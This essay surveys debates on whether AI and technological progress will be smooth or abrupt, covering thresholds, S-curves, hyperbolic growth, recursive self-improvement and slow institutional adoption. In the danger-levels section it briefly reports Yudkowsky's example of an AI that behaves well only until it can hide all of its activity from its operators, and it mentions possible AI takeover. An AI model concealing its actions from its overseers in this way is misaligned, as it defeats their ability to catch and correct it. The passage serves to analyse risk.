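With many professions, the average is a good guide only if they switch independently. If a hundred professions each switch in a random year of the ten, the number that have switched after five years will almost certainly be between 35 and 65. If they all switch after the same event, such as a court ruling, the number will be zero or 100. The average forecast is 50 in both cases, so a smooth forecast can be correct even if the change itself is abrupt.

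### Chain reactions and danger levels

The best-known modern version of this view about AI comes from MIRI. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that some measures of AI have risen smoothly. It compares this growth to adding uranium to a nuclear pile. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. Adding uranium raises this factor smoothly, but the reaction dies out if the factor is below one and grows on its own if it is above one.

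In the exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky compared neutron multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001. After 10,000 generations, a single neutron has on average about 22,000 descendants at the higher factor and about 1/22,000 at the lower, so a 0.2 percent difference in the factor determines whether the chain reaction grows or dies out.

The comparison proves that smooth inputs can have a threshold, but it is weaker evidence of how fast things move once they are past it. At a factor of 1.001, the neutrons need almost 700 generations to double. That is a short time in a reactor only because a generation of neutrons lasts a tiny fraction of a second. If a generation were instead an AI system that helps to build its successor in six months, a factor of 1.001 would mean a doubling in about 350 years, and a factor of 1.5 would mean a doubling in about ten months. The speed depends on the length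 of a generation and on how far the factor rises above one, and the pile provides neither value for AI. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review by the research group AI Impacts of arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), adds another reason for doubt, which is that positive feedback loops are common but very few move fast and far enough to dominate.

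The companion's main evidence for a threshold in intelligence is our own species. Human brains have much the same parts as chimpanzee brains and are three or four times larger. Our ancestors' brains grew step by step, yet only humans went to the moon. Christiano replied that evolution did not select apes for anything like building rockets, whereas AI companies try to make each system as useful as they can, so useful abilities should appear earlier and in weaker forms. Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human brain's machinery but less than 10 percent of our impact on the world, so a small addition can bring a huge range of abilities. The human case suggests that a threshold is possible, but Christiano's objection makes it a poor guide to how suddenly engineers would cross one.

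The case also doesn't show where the threshold is. *If Anyone Builds It* admits that nobody knows, and that the missing piece could be a model a few times larger or a decade of research. It concludes that people should act early, since they may get little warning. It also says its argument against building superintelligence depends only on AI continuing to improve until it surpasses people, not on a threshold.

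Gradual progress can also cross a danger level without any feedback, because safety often depends on who wins a contest. Chess ratings show how quickly the winner can change. In the standard Elo system, a player rated 382 points below an opponent can expect to score 10 percent, and one rated 382 points above can expect to score 90 percent. A program that gains 50 rating points a year needs about 15 years to go from 10 to 90 percent, while one that gains 400 a year needs less than two. Only the faster program would take its opponents by surprise, though both improve steadily.

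Yudkowsky gives concealment as an example of a danger level. An AI that can hide 95 percent of its activity from its operators has a reason to behave well, because they would probably catch it misbehaving. Once it is confident of hiding everything, it no longer has that reason, so a slight gain in its skill at hiding has reversed its best course of action. AI Impacts, the group behind the sceptical review, does not rule out this kind of danger. Its blog post *Will AI see sudden progress?* allowed that AI could take over the world "without a step change in anything", though its author thought this less likely.

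### People fill the gaps

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in another 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky that we should generally expect few sharp thresholds, because people will fill in for whatever AI can't yet do. If a project needs a hundred skills and AI has five, people supply the other 95, then 85 once AI has learned ten more. The project benefits a little from each skill AI gains and never has to wait for the whole set. Ngo thought culture had been a sharp threshold for early humans because nobody was there to fill their gaps. If they could have learned from another intelligent species, he thought, they would have developed more gradually.

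AI Impacts makes a similar point about self-driving cars. A car has to be good enough at everything before it can drive itself, and by then it may be far better than people at some things, such as noticing bicycles. So cyclists might suddenly become much safer when self-driving cars arrive. But a carmaker can sell the bicycle detector earlier, as a warning system for human drivers. AI Impacts concedes that combining people and machines has drawbacks.

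How much smoothing the gap-filling produces depends on what one counts. Suppose a project has ten tasks, done one after another. Each takes a person one day and a machine a hundredth of a day, and machines take over one task a year.

| Tasks done by machines | Length of project | Projects completed in the time one used to take |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 days | 1 |
| 1 | 9.01 days | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5.05 days | 2 |
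| 9 | 1.09 days | 9 |
| 10 | 0.1 days | 100 |

Each handover saves the same 0.99 days, so the time saved grows smoothly, as Ngo's argument suggests. But output grows about ninefold over the first nine years and then elevenfold in the tenth, when the last person leaves the process. People smooth the transition as long as the project needs them, but they also limit the project's speed, and that limit disappears all at once.

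Yudkowsky's answer to Ngo fits this pattern. He said that something like the gap-filling argument was already part of his view, and was why he expected AI to have little effect on economic output until it could bypass the human economy altogether. Before then, companies would build businesses run mostly by humans, with AI adding one thing it did well. On this view, people should expect a long smooth stretch before a sudden change, so the smooth stretch isn't evidence against one.

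But the table also assumes that a machine will eventually do the tenth task. In his comments on Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky observed that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and that bureaucracy takes up the rest of the time. If the law requires a human official to do the tenth task, and the official needs a day for it, the project will take at least a day however fast the machines become.

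## The view that the growth curve itself bends

The proof that an exponential curve has no knee holds only while the growth rate stays constant, and some writers argue that it changes. If they are right, the technology's own growth can have a real bend that shows on a log axis and stays at the same date when someone rescales the chart. Modis expects growth to slow as it nears a ceiling. Others expect it to speed up because a faster process overtakes a slower one, because growth reinforces itself, or because people invest heavily in a technology once it starts to matter.

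### Growth towards a ceiling

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis argues that every natural process that looks exponential is the early part of an S-curve. The simplest S-curve is the logistic, in which growth is proportional both to what the process has already achieved and to what remains. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply freely at first and slow down as they run out of grass. The formula is

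$$X(t) = \frac{M}{1+e^{-\alpha(t-t_0)}}$$

where $M$ is the ceiling, $t_0$ the midpoint and $\alpha$ the steepness. Long before the midpoint, the curve is almost the same as the exponential $E(t) = M e^{\alpha(t-t_0)}$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{X}{E} = 1 - \frac{X}{M}$$

The percentage by which the logistic falls below its matching exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. At 1 percent of the ceiling, the logistic is 1 percent below the exponential, at 10 percent it is 10 percent below, and at the midpoint it is half as high.

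Modis thinks most people would notice the difference between an exponential and a logistic curve once the exponential is 15 percent higher, which happens when the logistic reaches 13 percent of its ceiling. At that point the process can still grow about sevenfold. He also argues that nothing below a tenth of its final size can have a serious impact on society, just as a seedling below a tenth of its final height can still be eaten by rabbits. If the knee is when the impact becomes serious, it comes at around a tenth of the ceiling, and the process can then grow only about tenfold. In his examples, the knee came at 7 percent of the ceiling for American oil production, 8 percent for world population and about 12 percent for transistors per chip.

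The algebra is right, but it helps a forecaster only if the ceiling is known. At 1 percent of the ceiling, the shortfall is smaller than the errors in most data, so nobody can tell whether a trend has a hundredfold or a millionfold left to grow. The claim about the factor of ten then rests on the seedling example. But a technology's effect on society depends on what people need from it, which may have little to do with its physical limits. A pocket calculator can be good enough for its owner at a tiny fraction of the physically possible speed.

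Modis's own work shows how uncertain estimates of the ceiling are. The logistic curve he fitted to world population from 1900 to 2009 implies a ceiling of roughly 9 billion people. His fit to data from the time of Christ to 2000 gave a ceiling of 1.75 trillion. He put the error on that estimate at up to 75 percent, but even then it is far above 9 billion.

Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, gives a strong argument that physical growth must eventually slow. Even a civilisation that spread into space at the speed of light could reach a volume that grows only as the cube of time, and any exponential eventually outgrows a cube. The argument still allows a very long period of exponential growth first. According to Modis, Kurzweil also expects an eventual S-curve, but only after the singularity.

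A logistic curve has a midpoint whose date does not depend on the choice of units. At that point the curve is at half its ceiling and grows by more per year than at any other time. On a log axis, however, its slope falls from beginning to end, so that plot shows no point where an explosion starts.

### Chains of S-curves

Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve. In a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier on Edge, he argued that innovation joins these curves into a continuing exponential. Computing had already moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, transistors took over. He expected three-dimensional chips to follow integrated circuits.

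Such a chain can follow an exponential trend, on average, if two conditions hold. Suppose each technology has a ceiling $r$ times higher than the last, and a new one arrives every $\tau$ years. The average doubling time is then

$$T = \frac{\tau}{\log_2 r}$$

If new technologies arrive 20 years apart and each allows a thousandfold improvement, the doubling time is two years. If the next one takes 30 years to arrive, the doubling time rises to three years.

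Kurzweil expects the chain to continue because people search harder for a new approach as the old one nears its limits. That explains why they look for a successor, but not why they should find it on time or why it should bring the same improvement as the last. The economist Arnold Kling raised this objection, noting that Kurzweil had listed several technologies that might follow the shrinking of chips but had given no reason why they should keep to the same pace.

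Modis argues instead that a chain of S-curves has its own ceiling. He cites the stable chemical elements, which were discovered in four waves, and Italy's railways, which were built in three. In his model, the small curves get shorter as the large one nears its end. A worker who loads computers onto lorries and notices that the product names change three times as often as they used to could conclude that the underlying technology is about 87 percent exhausted. Kurzweil takes ever-faster changes of technology as a sign of acceleration, so the same observation leads the two men to opposite forecasts. Modis's examples don't settle whether computing is close to its limit, because they come from fields with clear limits of their own: Italy has only so much room for railways, and there are only so many stable elements.

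Tuomi doubts that there is a regular exponential to explain. He writes that Moore's Law "never was valid" and that it stayed popular because people could reinterpret it and choose the data that suited them. Kurzweil, by contrast, told Lanier that his exponential trends become clearer as he adds more devices. He asked whether Lanier could imagine a calculating machine from 1901 with better price-performance than one from 2001. But that comparison shows only that machines improved, which would also be true if progress were linear.

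The data support Soft Machines and Tuomi on different claims. Soft Machines' *Moore's Law, past and future* finds that a single exponential describes transistor density well for the five generations of chips from 1994 to 2002, with a doubling every 2.2 years. That is one physical measure over less than a decade. Tuomi's criticism is much stronger against the claim that components, speed and price all share one doubling time.

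### A faster process inside a slower one

A curve can also bend upward when it is the sum of two exponentials. Take a process that doubles every ten years and add one that starts a thousand times smaller but doubles every year:

$$x(t) = 2^{t/10} + 0.001 \cdot 2^t$$

The two parts are equal when $2^{0.9t} = 1{,}000$, which gives $t \approx 11.1$ years.

| Year | Slow part | Fast part | Total | Doubling time at the current rate |
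|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 9.9 years |
| 5 | 1.41 | 0.03 | 1.45 | 8.3 years |
| 8 | 1.74 | 0.26 | 2.00 | 4.6 years |
| 11 | 2.14 | 2.05 | 4.19 | 1.9 years |
| 14 | 2.64 | 16.4 | 19.0 | 1.1 years |
| 20 | 4.00 | 1,049 | 1,053 | 1.0 years |

On a log axis, the total looks like two straight lines joined by a curve, and its slope changes fastest where the two parts are equal. Changing the units multiplies both parts by the same number, so it doesn't move the date of the bend. The bend is a real trend break, even though each process grows at a constant rate. In year 5, a forecast of slow growth would still seem roughly right to someone who tracked only the total, while someone who measured the fast part separately would have seen it double every year from the start.

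The economist Robin Hanson applied this idea to the history of the world economy. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fits a sum of four exponentials to 54 estimates of world output going back to two million BC, with an average error of 1.8 percent.

One of the four, with a doubling time of 58 years, matched no obvious stage of history and seemed to be there only to make the industrial revolution gradual enough. Hanson preferred a version that combines an old part $x$ and a new part $y$ as

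$$(x^a + y^a)^{1/a}$$

With $a = 1$ this is a plain sum. A larger $a$ makes the transition sharper, and an $a$ close to zero makes it very slow. Hunting and farming competed for the same land and labour, and the fitted $a$ for the change from one to the other was 2.4. Farming and industry helped each other, and the fitted $a$ for that change was 0.094.

| Version | Growth mode | Doubling time | Largest part from | Speed-up over the previous mode |
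|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | |
| Plain sum | Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | about 270-fold |
| Plain sum | Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | about 15-fold |
| Plain sum | Industry | 15 years | 1903 | about 4-fold |
| Preferred | Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | |
| Preferred | Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250-fold |
| Preferred | Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140-fold |

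If another mode arrives with a similar speed-up, the preferred version gives a next doubling time of one to three weeks, while the plain sum gives anything from about three weeks to four years. Hanson had earlier estimated one month to four years in a June 1998 message, *Long-Run Growth Trends*. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, Hanson (2000) wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

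The forecast is only weakly supported, because it predicts the next transition from two or three past ones, and one of those is the change from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human output. Hanson tested both versions on the data up to 1900. The plain sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold, but his preferred version predicted only 22-fold.

Growth since then also counts against the preferred version. Its parameters imply that output at the start of this century should have doubled in about 13 years. Open Philanthropy puts the actual time at 19 years, from 2000 to 2019, which is also longer than the 15 years implied by the plain sum.

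Hanson's account suggests that an early sign of a new mode would be a small process that already grows at the new pace. For example, the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy took around a century to double. But he adds that most fast-growing processes slow down once the size of the economy limits them, so the fact that something small doubles every year is weak evidence that it will take over.

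### Growth that shortens its own doubling time

In hyperbolic growth, the pattern in Kurzweil's log-log chart, a single process keeps speeding up. The formula is

$$X(t) = \frac{C}{t^* - t}$$

where $C$ is a constant and $t^*$ the finite end date. Each doubling takes half the time left, so a century before $t^*$ the next doubling takes 50 years, the one after it 25 and the third 12.5. Seven doublings take 99.2 years, and infinitely many fit into the last ten months.

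On a log axis, the hyperbola steepens continuously and has no corner. No physical quantity can follow it all the way to $t^*$, so anyone who fits a hyperbola to real data is also predicting that the pattern will break before $t^*$.

World population is the classic example. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to it and published the result in *Science* as "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Hanson observes that the forecast of an infinite population became a notorious warning against taking a model too literally. If the world's population followed a hyperbola ending on 13 November 2026, then on 7 October, 37 days earlier, it would be on course to double in under three weeks.

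But the growth had been close to hyperbolic for a long time, and the economist Michael Kremer proposed a reason. In his model, which Sandberg describes, people have ideas, so technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the population. Better technology feeds more people, and the population grows until everyone is back at subsistence. The population's own percentage growth is then proportional to its size:

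$$\frac{dL}{dt} = cL^2$$

Here $L$ is the population and $c$ is a constant. The solution is a hyperbola. A population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate.

Population growth left this path in the 1970s. The model assumes that people turn every gain in output into more children, and they stopped doing so. Modis thinks the main cause was that higher living standards gave people things they would rather do than raise children. He points out that only China, with about a fifth of the world's people, imposed birth control on a whole nation. Biological limits would have ended hyperbolic growth soon afterwards anyway. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that doubling times much shorter than 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in fertility.

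Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, estimated the end date of the hyperbola in Kurzweil's *Countdown to Singularity*. He took the dates that Modis had compiled and turned the gap between milestones into a rate. The best fit was

$$y = \frac{2.054}{2029 - t}$$

where $y$ is the number of milestones per year. Kurzweil had called the pattern exponential without noticing that it has a finite end date. Korotayev doesn't expect an explosion in 2029. He takes the date as a sign that the pace of change will begin to slow.

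The fit has an $R^2$ of 0.999, but the data run from the origin of our galaxy to the 1990s. Over so many factors of ten, a curve can be far off in recent decades and still have an $R^2$ close to 1. Modis similarly objects that Kurzweil's exponential for the American economy correlated highly with the data but missed a bend that a logistic fitted better. Modis's own accelerating curve for the same milestones would have reached infinite change by about 2023, six years before Korotayev's date.

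Korotayev's formula can be tested against events. The last milestone in the list, the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, is dated to about 1995. By the formula, the next four should fall in roughly 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. In 2012, Modis saw no obvious candidate for a new milestone. A defender could now propose some, perhaps from AI, but choosing them after seeing the formula would invalidate the test.

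Poor data makes it hard to choose between these curves for the economy too. In Hanson's fit, the hyperbola had an average error of 10 percent, far more than his sums of exponentials did, and it reached infinity in 2004. But a commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* who had written a mathematical paper on the subject doubted that elaborate models of data this poor reveal more than an informal argument.

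### Machines that improve machines

AI Impacts suggests that the biological limit on population might not matter if machines could replace human labour. The statistician I. J. Good described a more direct feedback in 1965. If a machine surpasses people at every intellectual task, it also surpasses them at designing machines, so it can design a better one, which can do the same. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and that such a machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

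Whether growth would explode depends on how fast the design work gets harder. Suppose a machine takes a year to double its own ability, and a machine with twice the ability works twice as fast.

| Work needed for each doubling | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same as the last | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 6 weeks | infinite after two years |
| Twice the last | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | exponential |
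| Three times the last | 12 months | 18 months | 27 months | 40 months | ever slower |

So Good's feedback can produce a hyperbola, an exponential or a slowdown. His argument shows that the feedback exists, but not how difficult the work is.

Hanson takes the possibility of a faster growth mode seriously, but he thinks further improvements quickly get harder because people make the easiest ones first. Computers have made engineers far more productive for decades, yet Moore's Law did not accelerate, because chips became harder to design. He also argues that faster thinking by itself would cause a one-time jump in the size of the economy but need not raise its growth rate afterward. However, his evidence comes from people whose tools improved while their brains stayed the same, whereas Good's machine would improve the designer as well.

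The AI researcher François Chollet makes a stronger form of the objection in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012). He simulated a scientific field with a fixed number of possible discoveries, such as a hundred. Each discovery had a random impact and required a random amount of effort. Researchers arrived one after another with the same amount of effort available, and each chose the discoveries that would bring the most impact. Over 100 runs, the first researcher averaged 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246.

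Chollet took this as evidence that impact falls exponentially, and assumed that the discoveries of a self-improving AI would shrink by a constant factor in the same way. If the first brings an improvement $K$ and each later one is smaller by a factor $f > 1$, the total can never exceed

$$K + \frac{K}{f} + \frac{K}{f^2} + \dots = \frac{K}{1 - 1/f}$$

The AI speeds up as its knowledge grows, but its knowledge approaches a limit, so its speed levels off. Each discovery is also smaller than the last, so progress slows toward zero. Chollet calculated that computing resources would have to grow exponentially just to keep progress linear.

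The three scores only weakly support the assumption. The second researcher achieved 61 percent less than the first, but the third achieved only 21 percent less than the second. In an exponential decline, the percentage would be the same each time. Chollet chose the random values because he had no data. Once the total has a limit, eventual stagnation follows.

He concedes that progress might be exponential at first if enough large discoveries remain. In that case his model resembles an S-curve, and, as with Modis, its implications depend on the height of the ceiling. His argument is consistent with AI stagnating either slightly or far above human ability, and these outcomes would have very different effects on the world.

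### When response changes the growth rate

So far, the technology's growth has depended on the technology itself or on what it makes possible. It also depends on how much money and labour people put in, and how much they forbid. Suppose a technology grows at the rate $k_1$ until it reaches a threshold $C^*$ at time $t^*$, when people respond and change its growth rate to $k_2$. From then on,

$$x(t) = C^* e^{k_2(t - t^*)}$$

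A sudden response can bend a curve that was smooth until people reacted to it, changing its slope on a log axis at $t^*$. If the doubling time had been two years and new investment cuts it to one, the technology improves about 1,000-fold in the next ten years instead of 32-fold. If restrictions lengthen the doubling time to four years, it improves less than sixfold.

The chip industry had a feedback loop of this kind for decades. According to The Economist's *Double, double, toil and trouble*, better chips enlarged the market, and sales paid for research into smaller transistors and ever more expensive factories. Mollick adds that companies used forecasts based on Moore's Law as production targets, which helped make the forecasts come true. Tuomi rejects the idea that the law drove the industry. He thinks progress came mainly from within the chip industry and related firms, with little influence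 from what users wanted.

If The Economist is right, a feedback loop can run for decades without bending the growth curve upward. As the market grew, so did research budgets, but each improvement also cost more than the last. A loop bends the curve upward only when research effort grows faster than the difficulty of making further improvements.

Restriction can bend a curve downward. Modis cites nuclear power, whose share of the world's energy rose far more steeply in the 1970s than the shares of coal, oil and gas had at the same stage. Environmentalists then fought it and slowed it down. Modis believes they were unwitting agents of a self-regulating society and were really reacting to the speed of growth. His chart is also consistent with the simpler explanation that people were afraid of accidents, but under either explanation their opposition changed the technology's growth rate.

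Spending on AI, by contrast, is a current example of investment speeding up growth. Capital spending on AI, which pays for data centres and the chips inside them, rose steeply from 2025 to 2026. The amount of new computing power that companies can buy in a year is their spending multiplied by the computing power per dollar. Suppose, for illustration, that computing power per dollar improves by 40 percent a year and that growth in spending rises from 40 to 80 percent a year. The computing power bought each year would then double every nine months instead of about every 12.

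The faster growth in spending is a trend break if it lasts. If it lasts only one year, it is a jump, and spending then stays 29 percent above the old trend while growing at the old rate. Totals for 2025 and 2026 give only one growth rate, so they can't show which has happened.

The rise in spending does not show that AI itself is improving faster. Some of the money may go on higher prices for the same chips, and some of the chips will serve existing customers instead of training new systems. Companies may also be spending more because each improvement costs more than the last, in which case the extra money only keeps AI on its old trend. The rise is good evidence that companies can change their response within a year. Measurements of capability are needed to show whether that response has bent the curve of AI capability upward, and restrictions such as the pauses in AI training in 2026 may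 have bent it downward.

The limit that Hanson described for fast-growing processes also applies to spending. An industry that made up 1 percent of the world economy and grew by 80 percent a year would be as large as today's world economy in under eight years. Before then, either its growth must slow or the economy around it must begin to grow much faster.

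## The view that people and institutions smooth out technical change

A technology can improve suddenly but take effect slowly, because people have to pay for it, learn it and reorganize their work around it. Max More made this argument in reply to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who had predicted that machines of superhuman intelligence would overturn all the old rules, "perhaps in the blink of an eye". More's reply appears in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998), a collection of responses to Vinge.

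More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity." He doubted that superhuman intelligence would quickly follow human-level AI, and thought that even if it appeared overnight, its effects on the world would be continuous. A superintelligence would have to run experiments and wait for the results. It would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, most of which would be slower than itself. Physical changes would take time unless advanced robotics or nanotechnology already existed. A few superintelligences would therefore speed up the whole economy only fractionally.

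More and Kurzweil (2002) debated this point in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*. Drawing on his work with businesses, More said that companies had used computers for decades, but the effect on productivity became clear only in the mid-1990s, after they had changed how they worked. He added that projects to install customer relationship software often failed, even though the software worked, because firms had not adapted their procedures and staff incentives. He could not express these obstacles in a formula, but guessed that they might delay the transition by two to twenty years.

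Kurzweil answered that a surge was what he meant by passing the knee of the curve, and that two world wars and the Great Depression had barely affected the underlying trends. That is good evidence that computing is hard to stop, but More's claim was about how long people take to make use of it. Kurzweil addressed this more directly with data showing that each new technology was taking less time to reach a quarter of the US population, so the lag might shrink as the technology improved. Their dates ended up close, with Kurzweil at 2045 and More around the middle of the century.

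### Benford's resistive term

In the 1998 discussion, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford objected more briefly that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term" (quoted in full in Nielsen 1998, *Singularity*). By resistance he meant that nothing works perfectly. Anyone who tried to race ahead would be interrupted by glitches and power failures, and would still depend on everyone else for physical things.

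Whether this works as mathematics depends on how fast the resistance grows. Take a hyperbolic process that starts at $x = 1$ and would reach infinity after ten years:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{x^2}{10}$$

Now subtract a resistive term that cancels half of the growth at the start.

| Resistance grows in proportion to | Result |
|---|---|
| (no resistance) | infinite after 10 years |
| $x$ | infinite after 13.9 years |
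| $x^2$ | infinite after 20 years |
| $x^3$ | levels off at $x = 2$ |

So a resistive term can remove a singularity only if it eventually outgrows whatever drives the process. Glitches that take up a constant share of everyone's effort would only postpone the singularity. Nielsen, a physicist, raised the same doubt, suggesting that the interruptions might be temporary or that a superintelligence might find ways round them. Vinge thought superhuman beings would soon build their own infrastructure and stop depending on those they had left behind.

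Nielsen did find one useful idea in Benford's comment. Change happens on a different timescale for an individual than for a large group, so someone who has argued that a transition is fast for an individual still has to argue that it is fast for a large group.

### The slowest necessary step

More's slow partners set a limit in the same way as the last human worker on a ten-task project. If a machine makes nine hours of a ten-hour job instant, the worker still needs an hour for the rest, so output can rise at most tenfold.

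If a share $p$ of the work becomes $s$ times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1 - p + p/s}$$

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the IBM designer Gene Amdahl. With $p = 0.9$, a machine that is 10 times faster than a person raises output 5.3-fold, and one that is 100 times faster raises it 9.2-fold. Further improvements to the machine can add at most another 9 percent in total. This is the clearest way a sudden technical advance can turn into a modest change for everyone else.

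The tenfold limit applies when people want more of the same finished job, but often they can change the job instead. Suppose an engineer spends an hour setting up a problem and nine hours calculating how one design would behave. With a computer 100 times faster, she can spend the same hour on setup and test a hundred designs in the other nine, so the setup limits her much less. Whether testing a hundred designs is worth a hundred times as much as testing one depends on what she wanted the calculation for.

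Economists put the same question in terms of substitution. Nordhaus (2017) argues in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* that the outcome depends on how easily information can replace ordinary inputs and goods. If it can replace them easily, fast growth in computing can speed up growth in the rest of the economy. If people still need food, houses and haircuts in roughly the old proportions, computing gets cheaper and the slower industries take up a growing share of spending. Nordhaus's tests suggested that a sharp rise in growth was not near, though they used data from before the spread of large language models.

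### Adoption along an S-curve

Even a technology that works perfectly from its first day does not reach everyone at once. Most people hear about it from someone who already uses it, so adoption tends to follow the logistic curve, with users in place of rabbits. If $f$ is the share of people who have adopted,

$$\frac{df}{dt} = a f (1 - f)$$

where $a$ measures how quickly users win over non-users. The share climbs from 10 to 90 percent in about $4.4/a$ years. If $a$ is 0.44 a year, that takes ten years, and even in the busiest year only about 11 percent of the population adopts.

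The formula does not depend on how suddenly the invention appeared. But a more useful or cheaper invention probably has a higher $a$, and doubling $a$ halves the time. The model explains why adoption takes time, but does not determine whether it takes three years or thirty.

It also distinguishes the effect of people adopting at different times, which makes adoption gradual here, from the effect of a delay that is the same for everyone, which postpones a change without smoothing it. If a regulator bans a product for five years and then allows it everywhere, the jump comes five years late. On an exponential trend that doubles every two years, a constant delay of five years makes the effects 82 percent smaller on any given date, but they still double every two years.

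Denning (2018), in *The Profession of IT Navigating with Accelerating Technology Change*, argues that planners can't predict $a$ from a technology trend. An engineer may confidently predict that the next generation of chips will be twice as fast, but not how many people will buy them or how they will use them. That depends on business practice, social norms, market sentiment and the opinions of friends. Denning cites John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who warned against using technology trends to forecast adoption, and adds that people often see a disruption coming and take steps to avoid it. Forecasters who fit S-curves to adoption data usually hedge with a window of five to twenty years.

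This is a good argument against using a chart of chip speeds to predict when society will change, but unpredictable adoption isn't necessarily smooth.

Hesitant buyers can also slow the technology itself, because chipmakers rely on sales to pay for new factories, whose cost has doubled roughly every four years.

### Factories and electric motors

Buying a technology is often easier than putting it to use. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) tried to explain why productivity was growing so slowly during a wave of innovation in microelectronics and communications. He found a precedent in the electrification of factories.

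In a nineteenth-century factory, a steam engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Power stations opened in the early 1880s, but around 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the power for American factory machinery. Many owners who switched replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved them little.

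The larger gains came when each machine got its own motor. Workers could then run one machine without turning every shaft in the building. Managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work and, since the roof no longer had to hold up heavy shafting, put up lighter, single-story buildings. But this required a new factory, and an owner whose old one still worked had good reason to wait. Motors didn't supply about half of factory power until the early 1920s, some forty years after the first power stations.

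The history of electric motors in factories is strong evidence for delay but weaker evidence for smoothness, because the gains came fairly fast once they started. The motors had improved and spread for decades before enough factories were ready for them. Annual productivity growth in American manufacturing was then about five percentage points higher in the 1920s than in the 1910s, and David traced about half of that rise to electric motors.

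In the longer version of the essay, David (1989) warned against taking the comparison with computers too literally. An owner could leave an old factory standing for thirty years, while a firm can replace most of its software in a few. The need to reorganise applies in both cases, but the time it takes will vary by technology.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising also distorts the statistics. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain how in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). When a firm adopts a broadly useful technology, its staff spend time redesigning procedures, retraining and writing software. This work creates something valuable, but national accounts leave most of it out.

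A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a year. For two years, ten of them stop making units and reorganise the firm instead. The ten then return to production, and all 100 workers make 1.2 units a year each.

| Year | Workers | Units made | Measured productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 1 and 2 | 100 | 90 | 0.90 |
| 3 onwards | 100 | 120 | 1.20 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 percent and then rises by a third, which gives the curve its J shape. The ten workers were productive throughout, since they were building the new organisation. The statistics understate productivity while the firm invests and overstate productivity growth when the investment pays off. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated that, after correcting for such investment linked to computers and software, US productivity at the end of 2017 was about 16 percent higher than the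 official figure.

*The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a newsletter article written after David's death, connects the same idea to AI: because businesses have to learn and invest first, an important innovation may even seem to hurt productivity. But people can use this argument to excuse any disappointing result. A technology that will raise productivity in ten years and one that never will can look identical in the second year. To tell them apart, an analyst needs separate evidence that firms are reorganising, such as the hours they spend on it.

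### A forecast of leisure

Sometimes the expected social change never arrives. Jaron Lanier gives an example in *Postscript Re* (2000), where he criticises Kurzweil's trends. He says Time magazine predicted in 1966 that by 2000 nobody in America would have to work for a living, and that every citizen would receive a comfortable income by post. Americans kept working, even though technology and productivity continued to grow exponentially.

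The original essay, TIME's *The Futurists*, was a little more careful. It cited one estimate that only 10 percent of the population would have jobs, down from 40 percent in 1966, and another that even families without work would have $30,000 to $40,000 a year. Gizmodo's *What to do with all this leisure time?* puts the higher figure at almost $250,000 in 2007 money. This milder version was just as wrong, since nearly half of Americans had jobs in 2000.

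Lanier suggested several reasons, without claiming to have tested them. The public turned against nuclear power. Americans were locked into cars and motorways that did not scale well, wealth became less equal, and law and habit upheld the work ethic. Keeping computers running may also have created a good deal of work. He added that some opposing forces also grow exponentially, as when India's growing population absorbed the gains from high-yield crops.

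Lanier's contrast between technical success and social failure holds for productivity, but not for all of the essay's forecasts. Many of its technical forecasts failed too, including a permanent base on the moon, a landing on Mars and the near-elimination of viral disease. The sceptics also underestimated social change at least once, when they were sure that shopping from home would be possible but would flop because women liked to get out of the house. TIME did warn its readers that social and political changes are "far harder to forecast than technological ones".

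### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the fullest recent statement of this view. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet, and argue that AI will change the world through the same stages, over decades. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use the products, and firms, professions and laws adapt to them. Methods can improve very fast without firms, professions and laws adapting any faster.

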